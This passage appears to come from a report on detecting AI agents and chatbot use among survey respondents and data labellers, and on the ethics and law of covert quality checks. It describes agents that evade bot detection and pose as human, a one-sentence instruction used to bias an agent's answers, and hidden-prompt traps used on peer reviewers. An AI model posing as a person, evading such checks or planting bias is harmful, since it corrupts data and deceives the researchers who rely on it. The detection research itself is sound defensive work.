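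Agents could also make sabotage easier. Westwood added one sentence telling the agent never to give answers that were negative towards China. Asked to name America's main military rival, the agent chose China 86% of the time without that sentence and 12% with it. In another experiment, he told the agent to favour a political party, and its answers shifted while its stated party affiliation hardly changed. A saboteur could use such agents to bias labels on one subject from many accounts, while the rest of the work looked normal. Dividing a job among 500 raters limits the harm one saboteur can do only if the accounts belong to 500 different people.

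### Is the threat overstated?

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think Westwood showed much less than his title suggests. They distinguish between people who use a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates on a survey platform without any human involvement. Westwood's agent was the second kind. An agent of the third kind would need an account with a believable history, and would have to avoid the platform's checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood hasn't released his code, so nobody else can test his results.

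One of the five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply in May 2026. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon adds that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with those of real people, and invites him to test the agent against Prolific's checks.

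Gordon had already tested those checks on people from Prolific with high approval ratings and on five AI agents, each of which took the survey 25 times. Four were commercial products, and Prolific had built the fifth to avoid detection. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports these results:

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
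| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Questions that AI can answer but people can't | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |

According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's check flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. However, the 125 surveys came from only five agents, so the result is weak evidence of how the check would perform against a differently designed agent.

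Gordon then led a larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which used the check on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor and resembled those of old-fashioned bots, whereas chatbots the team tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Differences between the platforms' human respondents mattered several times more for data quality than AI agents did. However, these results can't account for agents that the check missed.

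Prolific funded the study, and two of its authors work for the company. A third used to advise it, and the rest are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific hadn't paid them. Prolific also promises customers twice their money back for any AI agent it misses, so it has a lot to gain from a reputation for catching them. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined to collaborate on the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said nobody outside the company could verify the results, because it hadn't given external researchers access to the check. Both sides are asking others to trust a tool they can't inspect. Publishing the details would allow independent tests, but would also help people who want to cheat.

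Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), who don't have this conflict of interest, found something in between in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, then kept the five that almost all the people passed and many agents failed. These included tests based on typing patterns and hidden instructions. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of the five, but every commercial agent with simple instructions did.

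The researchers then used the five tests on seven platforms. The failure rate was 41% on MTurk and 6% on Prolific, which wasn't significantly different from the rate in person. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers. Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that platforms with low failure rates had sign-up procedures that would make it hard to launch many agents, which supports one of Rothschild and colleagues' main arguments.

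The team also asked outside experts to build agents that could avoid detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the tests. A seventh designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey, and the four tests tried on that agent never caught it. This is only one agent, but it suggests that the tests' success depends heavily on keeping them secret. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests and developing new ones so that cheats can't prepare for them.

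The researchers weren't very worried about the seventh agent, because it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. But that is only about $17 an hour, and Meta paid its annotators $28 to $90 an hour. If an agent could rate chatbot answers at a similar cost, cheating on a job like Meta's would be profitable.

### How many workers use chatbots?

Workers who get help from a chatbot seem to be more common than AI agents working independently. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model for a text-summarising task. Even when they asked workers not to, up to 24% still did, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026).

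Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured chatbot use in the summer of 2025 with a survey about drones and privacy. They recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected people of using a chatbot if they copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk. With so few people, the true rate on Prolific could be from about 2% to 19%.

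| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for AI agents | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Signs of automation | 1% or less | 11% to 16% |

The percentages for MTurk vary so much partly because the studies counted different things. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so the figures for Prolific are more relevant to future projects. None of these studies measured preference raters, who mostly click rather than write.

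People who use a chatbot may not use it for every question. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice reading comprehension test, compared with 91% of everyone else. Every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly, so they suspect that some people had a chatbot write their open-ended answers and then clicked carelessly through the rest. A preference rater who did this would submit random labels with excellent explanations. Ordinary gold questions would catch this, but an audit of the explanations, like those for Meta and PrivacyAlign, would not.

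Checks for very fast work would also miss chatbot use, because suspected chatbot users were, if anything, slower, with a median time of about ten minutes compared with six for the others. Unfamiliar open-ended questions worked better. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users chose a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, and only one other person did.

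Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four to zero, which could have been chance. On MTurk they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of people still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

AI can also influence labels when the developer allows its use. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Models scored much better against these labels than against labels from people working alone. A developer that asks people to approve a model's suggestions could overestimate the model in the same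 way.

Recording when workers paste text can't identify someone who reads a chatbot's answer and then clicks the matching option. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes finding such workers by looking for agreement between workers that an AI model's answers can't explain, which should appear among honest workers but not among those copying a chatbot. The researchers tested this on toxicity and preference labels, but they simulated the unreliable workers.

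### Hidden text that only a model would follow

Another way to catch chatbot users is to hide an instruction in the task that a person won't see but a model will read and may follow. The largest published use of this method was at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. Its peer reviewers resemble the supervisors of advanced AI because they judge difficult work and their verdicts are hard to check.

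*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) gives the organisers' account. Some reviewers were banned from using language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the more permissive rule had to follow the ban, so everyone under the ban had agreed to it.

Allowing any AI use makes enforcement harder. In surveys before ICML, about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a language model to polish their reviews. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* points out that organisers who allow this can no longer use certain detectors, which would presumably flag polished reviews as well as those written by a model.

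The organisers hid an instruction in every paper telling any language model to include two phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. They calculated a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden instruction.

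They caught 506 reviewers who had used a language model in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews submitted. The organisers deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were the designated reviewers for papers submitted to ICML, which rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2% of submissions. Some other papers then needed new reviewers.

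The true number of violations was probably higher, because the trap mainly caught people who gave the whole paper to a model and pasted its answer into the review. Even then, it could miss some, since in tests shortly before the submission deadline most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The 1% also includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those who had agreed not to must have been higher.

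NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer said that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship peer review depends on. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, argued that the trap wouldn't solve peer review's bigger problems. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from chatbots.

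Reviewers who find the hidden text may also blame the paper's authors for it. Auer saw the text when he converted a paper to another file format, and he thought the authors had put it there to cheat. He initially rejected the paper, but changed his mind after finding a similar instruction in a second paper and reading about it on Reddit. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but other reviewers may have rejected papers without asking.

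A trap in a labelling task could also catch a blind worker whose screen reader reads the hidden text aloud. A developer should therefore have a person review every flagged case, as ICML did.

### Does the trap survive being announced?

ICML's trap worked at least partly, catching 506 people even though it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. People who paste in a chatbot's review without reading it closely may also not follow news about the conference. But ICML can't tell how many people changed their behaviour because they had heard about the trap, or how many simply avoided it. A conference could test this by telling a random half of its reviewers about the trap and comparing the two groups, though the other half would probably hear about it too.

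Announcing hidden text gives away more than announcing gold questions does. A rater who knows that 5% of pairs are gold still has to work out which ones, but a reviewer who knows about hidden text can look for it and remove it. Some agents may also recognise such instructions and ignore them, as Rilla and colleagues warn. Announced hidden text therefore works mainly against careless people. However, honest people who find it will know who put it there, which would have prevented Auer's mistake.

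An announcement could also change how honest people behave. Rilla and colleagues think telling participants about bot detection may discourage casual chatbot use, but may also make them self-conscious or suspicious that everyone else is using AI. They don't test which effect is stronger.

Announcing the rule can also work because some commercial agents refuse to break it. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three agents to complete their survey, with and without a page requesting answers from real people. Claude finished 17 of 30 attempts without the request and none with it. Perplexity's agent finished 21 of 30 without it and 7 with it, and Gemini refused every time. The agents that finished usually admitted using AI when asked in the survey. Westwood's agent, which was told to pose as a person, never admitted to being an AI model, so a visible rule is much less effective against someone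 determined to break it.

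## Is it ethical to check research participants without telling them?

Researchers can usually justify hiding which items are checks, but not hiding that people can lose pay by failing them. American research ethics rules allow some secrecy when the risks are low and the study couldn't work without it. They are much stricter about secrets that would affect someone's decision to take part. Experts disagree about whether these rules protect people who label data for AI. The main federal rule also generally doesn't bind companies doing their own research.

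### The argument from consent

The case against covert checks goes like this:

- People can consent to a study only if they know what would matter to their decision.
- It would matter to them that the researchers will test them, and might not pay them if they fail.
- If the researchers keep quiet about this, people haven't properly consented.

The principle about consent comes from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979 (reprinted in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Read the Belmont Report*). The commission wrote that withholding information people need for a considered judgement shows a lack of respect for them, unless there are compelling reasons. It suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. Volunteers may want to know more about the risks than patients do, because volunteers don't need the study for their own care.

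Whether a check would matter to people depends on what happens if they fail. Suppose a task pays $6 and contains 20 gold questions, and a careful worker misses 3% of them. If the researchers refuse to pay anyone who misses three or more, this worker has about a 2% chance of losing the money, so the average payment is $5.88. If they refuse to pay after a single miss, the chance is 46% and the average payment is $3.24. Workers who don't know the rule can't work out how much they should expect to earn.

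There is little evidence that knowing about checks changes whether many people take part. When Blackmore warned some students that they might lose course credit, about as many finished her survey as in the group she didn't warn. But people who would take part anyway may still want to know about the checks, for example to decide how much time to spend on each question.

### The argument from harmlessness

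Defenders of covert checks can reply with an argument of their own:

- The check doesn't harm anyone.
- Telling people about it might make it useless.
- Careless answers waste the effort of the researchers and of everyone who answered carefully.
- Researchers may therefore keep the check secret.

The point about wasted effort has some support. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research*, Nadler and colleagues couldn't use 37% of the data from 46 online studies because participants failed attention checks. That figure may overstate the loss, since Lundmark and colleagues found that removing a similar share of respondents barely changed the results of 66 experiments.

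Participants shouldn't necessarily bear the burden of preventing waste, even if the waste is large. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers* that researchers are responsible for the quality of their data. *Are We The Baddies?* (2025) adds that researchers who pay badly may be getting the data they deserve. Both papers give researchers a reason to try better pay and clearer tasks before testing participants secretly.

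Researchers can tell participants that some questions are gold questions, which have known answers, without making the checks useless, as long as they don't say which ones. The argument for keeping checks secret also assumes that no open method would work as well, and researchers would have to show that for each study.

### Three cases

The arguments lead to different conclusions for an unpaid survey with one instructed item, a paid task in which anyone who fails the check gets nothing, and a study in which a judge reads a false answer that the researchers wrote but attributed to a chatbot.

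| | Unpaid survey | Paid task | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would people want to know beforehand? | Few would | Nearly all would | Many would |
| Is the check harmless? | Almost entirely | No, people can lose money | Only if nobody goes on believing the answer |
| Would announcing that checks exist defeat it? | No | No | Not for quality control, but perhaps for an experiment |

The argument from consent is weak in the unpaid survey. The item states which answer to select, so people learn about the check as soon as they read it, and they can leave without losing anything. Few of Muller and colleagues' respondents minded such items. Leaving out an explanation hardly wrongs anyone, though giving one would be considerate, and Shamon and Berning's results suggest it would do no harm.

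In the paid task, the check can't be defended as harmless, because it can cost people their pay. The check would still work if researchers told people about that penalty. Researchers could also protect their data without the penalty, by paying people who fail the check and leaving out their answers.

It is harder to say whether planting a wrong answer is ethical. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a safe dose of a drug, and the researchers change it to ten times that dose and tell the judge that the answer is the chatbot's own, unaltered. The judge might remember the wrong dose, or stop trusting a chatbot that had been right. If the aim is to keep reviewers alert, the researchers don't need to lie. Yin and colleagues' scheme depends on reviewers knowing that some answers contain planted errors. But if the aim is to learn how people judge answers when they don't suspect anything, even a general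 warning could change the result, so the researchers would have to justify deceiving people.

### Withholding and deceiving

When researchers include an unannounced gold question, they withhold information from the rater, who sees an ordinary-looking pair of answers and has been told nothing false about it. They deceive the rater if they write in the instructions that all the items are real. Similarly, an observer who stands in a hospital corridor and counts how often staff clean their hands is withholding information, but giving the staff a cover story would be deception.

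People can also deceive with true statements. The call-centre company in Nagin and colleagues' experiment gave its staff accurate reports of some failed calls but withheld many others, so that audits would look rarer than they were. That goes beyond keeping quiet about the audit rate, because the company wanted staff to believe something false.

A check can be deceptive even if researchers announce it. Blackmore's empty threat to withhold course credit may have been kinder than a real one, but it was less honest than an undisclosed gold question.

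Researchers mislead participants more when they don't correct a reasonable assumption. Experienced online workers expect attention checks, so a researcher who doesn't mention them is hiding little. But few of these workers would expect to lose the whole fee for one mistake in the last minute, so not telling them about that rule is more misleading.

Deception is usually harder to justify than silence. Raters who are told nothing about checks can still wonder and ask about them, but telling raters that all the items are real removes their reason to ask. The Belmont commission required researchers always to answer direct questions about a study truthfully. If a rater asks whether some pairs are tests, the researcher can honestly reply, "Yes, but I can't tell you which ones," which keeps the gold questions usable.

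Deception can also make people doubt later instructions. A judge who discovers one planted answer might assume that the next dangerous answer is also planted, even when the model wrote it.

### What the research rules allow

The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information from participants beforehand only if the study truly needs the secrecy, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to inform participants afterwards where appropriate. Researchers must never hide risks to get people to cooperate. They must also distinguish information whose disclosure would ruin the study from information that would just be inconvenient to give.

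These conditions favour hiding which items are gold, because naming them would ruin the check. But they count against hiding a possible loss of pay, because that is a risk to the participant and researchers can disclose it without naming any item.

The Common Rule, which opens the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), is the main US regulation on research with people. *When Scientists Deceive* (2021) explains that the rule requires researchers to tell participants the material facts about a study's purpose, procedures and likely consequences. Researchers can disclose less in two ways.

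An ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board (IRB), can waive or change some consent requirements. The research must involve no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver or change, which must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the board should also require researchers to give participants the relevant information afterwards. A researcher could argue that a study of normal attentiveness is impossible if participants expect to be tested. It would be much harder to use that argument to justify concealing the conditions under which participants won't be paid.

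The other is an exemption for low-risk research, including brief and harmless "benign behavioral interventions". Under the rule quoted in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, a study that deceives people about its nature or purposes qualifies only if they agree to the deception beforehand, after being told that they "will be unaware of or misled" about those things. A gold question hides part of the procedure, but usually not the study's nature or purpose, so this requirement arguably doesn't apply to it. Some universities are stricter. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* requires advance agreement for incomplete disclosure as well as for deception, even in exempt surveys.

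HHS (2017) published an advisory committee's guidance on this exemption, with nine worked examples. In one, diners agree to fill in a survey after their meal, knowing that the researchers will explain some aspects of the study only at the end. They don't know that the study is about tipping, or that the researchers have randomly chosen whether to suggest a service charge. The committee thought this study would be exempt. In another, students use a simulated dating app, and a member of the research team rejects them. That study wouldn't be exempt, even though the students know that the researchers are withholding something, because many of the students would feel ashamed or humiliated.

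The committee also accepted a study that times how long students spend on a word puzzle with no solution. The committee didn't discuss whether an unsolvable puzzle counts as deception, though the students would presumably assume it had an answer. A planted error relies on a similar assumption, so there is some doubt about how the committee would classify one.

Two other conditions would exclude many labelling projects. The intervention must take at most a few hours on a single day, so the exemption wouldn't cover weeks of rating under experimental checks. If researchers keep records that identify people and could damage their job prospects or reputation, an ethics board has to review the privacy protections. A list of workers who failed the checks would probably be such a record.

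The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) requires psychologists to tell participants about incentives and about anything foreseeable that might affect their willingness to take part. Psychologists can skip consent for an anonymous questionnaire that is unlikely to cause distress or harm, as long as a leak of the answers wouldn't hurt anyone's finances, job prospects or reputation. The unpaid survey fits this exception, but a task that can lower a worker's approval rate doesn't fit it well.

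The code allows deception only if the study has significant value and no effective honest method is feasible. A planted answer meant only to keep reviewers alert would fail the second requirement, since announced checks could do the same. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) adds the stricter condition that researchers shouldn't deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to participate.

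The APA code treats consent as implied when a psychological assessment is a routine part of an organisation's activities, such as a test that people agree to take when applying for a job. By analogy, someone who accepts a labelling job might expect occasional quality checks, though that wouldn't justify telling them that there were none.

The current version of the code dates from 2017, and the APA is revising it. In August 2025 the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that a task force was working through public comments and that another round would follow. The new version was still a draft in August 2026, according to the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

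### Why paid participants should get a warning even if it doesn't work

Most studies of warnings test whether they improve data. Agley and Mumaw (2024), in *Warning Crowdsourced Study Participants About Possible Consequences for Inattentive Participation*, argue that researchers who may withhold pay should warn participants whether or not the warnings improve data.

Agley and Mumaw wrote in response to Brühlmann and colleagues, who had cited an earlier study by Agley as an example of researchers using warnings in the hope of discouraging carelessness. Agley had included the warning because federal guidance tells researchers to explain the terms of payment during consent, including when participants would get only part of the money or none. He hadn't predicted that the warning would have any effect. Mumaw had reviewed the study for the university's ethics programme.

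Agley and Mumaw recommend that a warning contain at least four elements. For a labelling task, it might look like this:

| What the warning should cover | Example |
|---|---|
| That there are checks | "Some items test whether you are reading carefully." |
| What happens to people who fail | "If you miss more than two, the task will end and we won't pay you for it." |
| What they should do then | "Please return the task without submitting it." |
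| What happens if they don't | "If you submit it anyway, we will reject it, which will lower your approval rate." |

None of this reveals which items are checks, so a partly disclosed check can satisfy all four elements. The example also gives the pass mark. Agley and Mumaw don't ask for this, but it can greatly affect what a job is worth.

They advise against vague threats, such as the "additional penalties" in the warning that Brühlmann and colleagues tested. A worker can't weigh a penalty without knowing what it is. A clear warning also protects the researcher if a worker who loses pay complains to the ethics board.

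The federal guidance doesn't apply to exempt research, which includes many online surveys. Agley and Mumaw point out that universities often apply the same principles to exempt studies out of respect for participants. Other countries may have different rules, but the reasoning about consent doesn't depend on American law.

Warning participants about a penalty doesn't necessarily make it fair. *Data collection*, a chapter of a psychology methods textbook, calls it a clear violation of research ethics to withhold pay because of how people perform in experiments. It also cites an estimate that online workers earned about $2 an hour on average, and that fewer than 5% earned at least the US minimum wage. People who depend on such work may accept harsh terms because they can't afford to refuse.

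In *Ethical Approaches to Obtain High-Quality Crowdsourced Data*, Agley accepts refusing payment in some cases. He recommends telling the ethics board in advance if a study will pay only people who pass the checks and finish. He also advises rejecting clearly fraudulent requests for payment, such as one from someone who failed a check, left the study and then claimed to have completed it. Refusing to pay someone who lied about finishing is easier to defend than refusing to pay someone who misread a question.

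### Agreeing to be deceived

Authorised deception is a compromise for studies in which researchers can't tell participants everything. The researchers tell people before they join that some features of the study will be hidden or misdescribed, and people can decline to take part. Brown University recommends telling people that the researchers won't explain some parts until the study ends.

The idea of authorised deception comes from research on placebos, which are treatments with no active ingredient. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* describes an experiment in which 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome were told they would receive four drugs that had worked in earlier studies. They actually received one drug in two forms and two placebos, and their usual doctor ran the experiment. With authorised deception, the women would have known beforehand that some of what they were told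 would be untrue.

People who expect deception may behave differently. Martin and Katz tested this in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process* by randomly assigning healthy volunteers to enter a pain experiment with or without first agreeing to be deceived. The agreement didn't significantly change how many people joined, how many stayed or how much the placebo reduced their pain. In another trial, patients having a wisdom tooth removed all got the same painkiller, but researchers told some it was expensive and others it was inexpensive. Peak pain didn't differ significantly between patients who had agreed to be deceived and those who hadn't.

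Researchers have also used the method with mental tasks. In *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, participants knew they might not get complete information about part of the study. Some then did a real training exercise while believing they were in the control group, and others were in the control group while believing they were doing the real training. But everyone got the same notice, so the experiment can't show whether the notice affected them.

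These results may not apply to planted errors. A patient can't tell whether a painkiller is expensive by concentrating harder, but a judge who expects false answers can look for them. Clifford and Jerit's audit message showed that telling people about a test can change how they do on it. That change would suit a developer that only wants careful work, but it would give the wrong result to a researcher measuring how often unsuspecting judges miss errors.

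A vague notice would probably cause less of this problem than one that mentions false answers. Researchers could test this by giving the vague notice to a random half of the judges and comparing how many planted errors each half found. But a vague notice wouldn't be enough if judges could lose money by failing, because they would be agreeing to a surprise without knowing that their pay was at risk.

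### Explaining the check afterwards

Debriefing means telling people after a study what the researchers hid and why. The APA code requires psychologists who deceive people to explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when each person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. Participants can then withdraw their data.

Waiting until data collection ends also keeps participants from revealing the gold questions to others who haven't started. A developer that reuses its gold questions for years could instead tell departing raters how many items were checks without identifying them. But if an item contained a false claim that a rater might act on, such as the wrong dose, the developer should correct the claim immediately and stop using the item with anyone that rater might talk to.

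Debriefing can correct a false belief, but it comes too late for people to make an informed choice about taking part. Someone who learns at the end that they won't get paid has already done the work. People who quit early may never see the explanation.

Debriefing can also be unpleasant. In the dating-app example, HHS's advisory committee expected many students to feel humiliated by the debriefing as well as the rejection. A doctor who learns that she approved seven out of ten planted errors might also feel humiliated.

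Some evidence suggests that debriefing limits the damage to people's mood and attitudes, but they may still resent having been deceived. *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients* reports patients' loss of trust on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant losing all trust. For a placebo that improved their condition, the median was 6 if it was given without their knowledge and 2 if it was given openly, so a good result didn't make the secrecy acceptable to everyone. Those patients were considering medical treatment, and people would probably mind a hidden gold question much less.

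### When a careful worker fails

Claiming that a check is harmless also assumes that it catches the right people. No check always does, and on many platforms a failure can stay on a worker's record. Suppose a worker has had 200 tasks approved and none rejected, and then three requesters each reject one task because of a mistake on an attention check. The worker's approval rate falls to 98.5%. Under a 99% requirement like PrivacyAlign's, they couldn't take the job until they had another 97 tasks approved in a row.

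The burden can also fall unevenly. In Muller and colleagues' survey, 24% of Latino respondents failed at least one check, compared with 8% of white respondents. If the researchers had refused to pay people who failed, Latino respondents would have lost their pay three times as often as white respondents. Many would have lost it unfairly, because people who failed were no more likely than the others to contradict themselves about their life satisfaction. The Belmont commission considered it unjust to burden people unduly or to deny them, without good reason, something they are entitled to.

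Rejecting someone's work requires stronger evidence than leaving it out of an analysis. If a researcher wrongly excludes a worker's answers, the study loses a little data and the worker is unaffected. If the researcher wrongly rejects the work, the worker can lose both this payment and future jobs. Accusing someone of sabotage requires even stronger evidence.

*Rationale and Study Checklist for Ethical Rejection of Participants* (Agley, Mumaw and Johnson, 2024) provides a checklist for deciding when rejection is ethical. Agley and Mumaw also recommend limiting how much unpaid work people do before a check can remove them. If a check came in the first two minutes, someone who failed it would lose two minutes' work instead of half an hour's. Researchers could also show workers the item they missed and let them appeal. If researchers don't want to reveal a gold question, a colleague who wasn't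 involved in the decision could review the appeal.

### Are annotators research subjects at all?

The Common Rule protects human subjects, but many AI researchers don't think annotators are human subjects. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) looked at 703 papers that used online workers, all from leading language-technology conferences. Only 14 mentioned that an ethics board had reviewed or exempted the work.

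Recent papers still disagree:

| Paper | How it treated the annotators |
|---|---|
| *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) | A Stanford ethics protocol covered their recruitment, training and supervision |
| *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) | An ethics committee approved the study, and raters signed a consent form and could withdraw |
| *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) | No approval, because the annotation was "innocuous" |
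| *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) | No approval, because the annotators were workers and not human subjects |

Researchers can't skip ethics review just because a covert check is harmless. Low-risk research with human subjects may be exempt from full review, but the ethics board or another official at the institution has to decide that, not the researchers. The claim that annotators aren't human subjects is a better reason to skip review, because research without human subjects doesn't need it.

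Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that most of the labels workers supply aren't about the workers themselves. If supplying information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of a research team would be one. A researcher who marks the verbs in a sentence isn't considered a subject of her own research, so a worker who does the same task isn't a subject either.

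Shmueli and colleagues think the distinction is harder to make. Labels for hate speech can reveal a worker's politics, and MTurk automatically gives researchers the time spent on each task. They also consider a worker's ID identifiable private information because it is linked to the person's name and bank account.

Preference labels are a particularly unclear case. Guidance from one university, cited by Shmueli and colleagues, says that asking people what they think about something usually produces information about them. Guidance from another, cited by Kaushik and colleagues, says that questions about products or policies may not. The purpose of the labels could settle some cases. OpenAI wanted its raters to apply its researchers' preferences, which is more like doing part of the researchers' work. Meta wanted to know what people in five countries preferred, which is more clearly information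 about those people.

A gold question always produces information about the worker, because it is meant to show how carefully they work. On Kaushik and colleagues' reading, the worker is a human subject if the researchers analyse the results to learn something general about workers, but not if they use them only to manage the project. A university team that told a randomly chosen half of its raters about the checks and compared the two groups would therefore be doing research on human subjects, even if the same checks would have been ordinary quality control without the comparison.

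This creates a loophole. One team could publish a dataset showing which anonymous workers had failed gold questions, and another team could study who failed. Perhaps neither would need approval, because the first team didn't analyse information about the workers and the second never interacted with them or knew who they were. If so, no ethics board would have asked whether the workers knew about the checks. Kaushik and colleagues propose closing the loophole by extending the rule to researchers who release such information. They also want ethics boards to consider related studies together, so that one team can't avoid review by splitting a project in two.

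The Common Rule applies only to institutions that receive federal funds or have agreed to follow it. Shmueli and colleagues note that it typically doesn't cover research in industry, and worry that requiring approval for all crowdwork would put universities at a disadvantage. An AI company could therefore run the same covert check as a university without asking an ethics board. Workers in both places would have the same interest in knowing how they might lose their pay. For workers who aren't research subjects, Kaushik and colleagues think protection should come from the rules on employment and workplace safety.

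## What must paid supervisors be told under labour law, data protection law and platform rules?

In Europe, companies generally have to tell paid supervisors that their work is checked, what data the company records and what can happen to people who fail. Companies can still keep secret which items are checks. In most of the United States, they don't have to tell supervisors any of this, especially freelancers who work from home. Crowdsourcing platforms add their own rules about when a customer can refuse to pay.

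These rules cover many people research ethics leaves out, such as raters a company hires to improve its own chatbot. Employment law can apply because the raters work for the company. Data protection law applies because the company keeps information about identifiable people, such as a gold score linked to a worker's account.

### What does European data protection law require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied throughout the European Union since 2018. It also covers companies elsewhere that monitor people's behaviour inside the EU, so an American developer that tracks raters in Italy has to follow it.

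Under Article 13, a company that collects information from someone must tell them at the time what the information is for, the legal grounds for using it, who will receive it and how long the company will keep it. If software alone makes decisions that seriously affect people, the company must also explain the logic and the likely consequences.

In the project with 500 raters, the developer could cover the main point with a sentence such as "We score some of your answers to assess your work, and we may stop sending you work if your score is low." It wouldn't have to list the gold questions, but it couldn't leave this sentence out just because secrecy would help it catch people. Article 13's only built-in exception is for things the person already knows, although national laws can add others, such as for criminal investigations.

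The GDPR also requires companies to handle personal data fairly. A European company would therefore struggle to defend doing what the American call centre did in 1994, when it gave staff only selected audit results to make audits look rarer than they were.

A notice can satisfy the law without deterring anyone. In Brühlmann and colleagues' experiment, many MTurk workers skimmed even a short warning, and fewer people would read the same words in a long privacy policy.

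Raters can also ask for a copy of the information a company holds about them, which might reveal its gold questions. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his marked exam script, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data but the exam questions were not. By analogy, a rater could probably see their own answers and scores, but the company could withhold the questions. If only the gold answers had marks, though, the rater could work out which items were gold. The company would therefore want to release only totals, but it is unclear whether the GDPR allows that.

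### Reading an employee's messages

Workers in Europe also have a right to private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention binds governments, so when a private employer monitors a worker, the European Court of Human Rights decides whether the country's courts protected the worker well enough.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a European Court of Human Rights case, an employer had told a man to create a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of the internet. For nine days in July 2007 it recorded his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and then dismissed him.

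The employee knew about the ban, but it wasn't clear whether he had known about the monitoring before it began. He signed a notice about it sometime between 3 and 13 July, and the Romanian courts never established whether this was before the recording began on 5 July. No one had told him in advance how much the company would monitor, or that it might read what he wrote. The judges held that an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They found a violation of Article 8 by eleven votes to six, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017).

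A labelling company's rule against something doesn't count as notice of how the company enforces it. Telling raters not to use chatbots, for example, doesn't inform them that software is recording everything they type and paste. A gold question is much less intrusive than the monitoring of Bărbulescu, because the company looks only at answers the rater has submitted as work.

### When the court accepted hidden cameras

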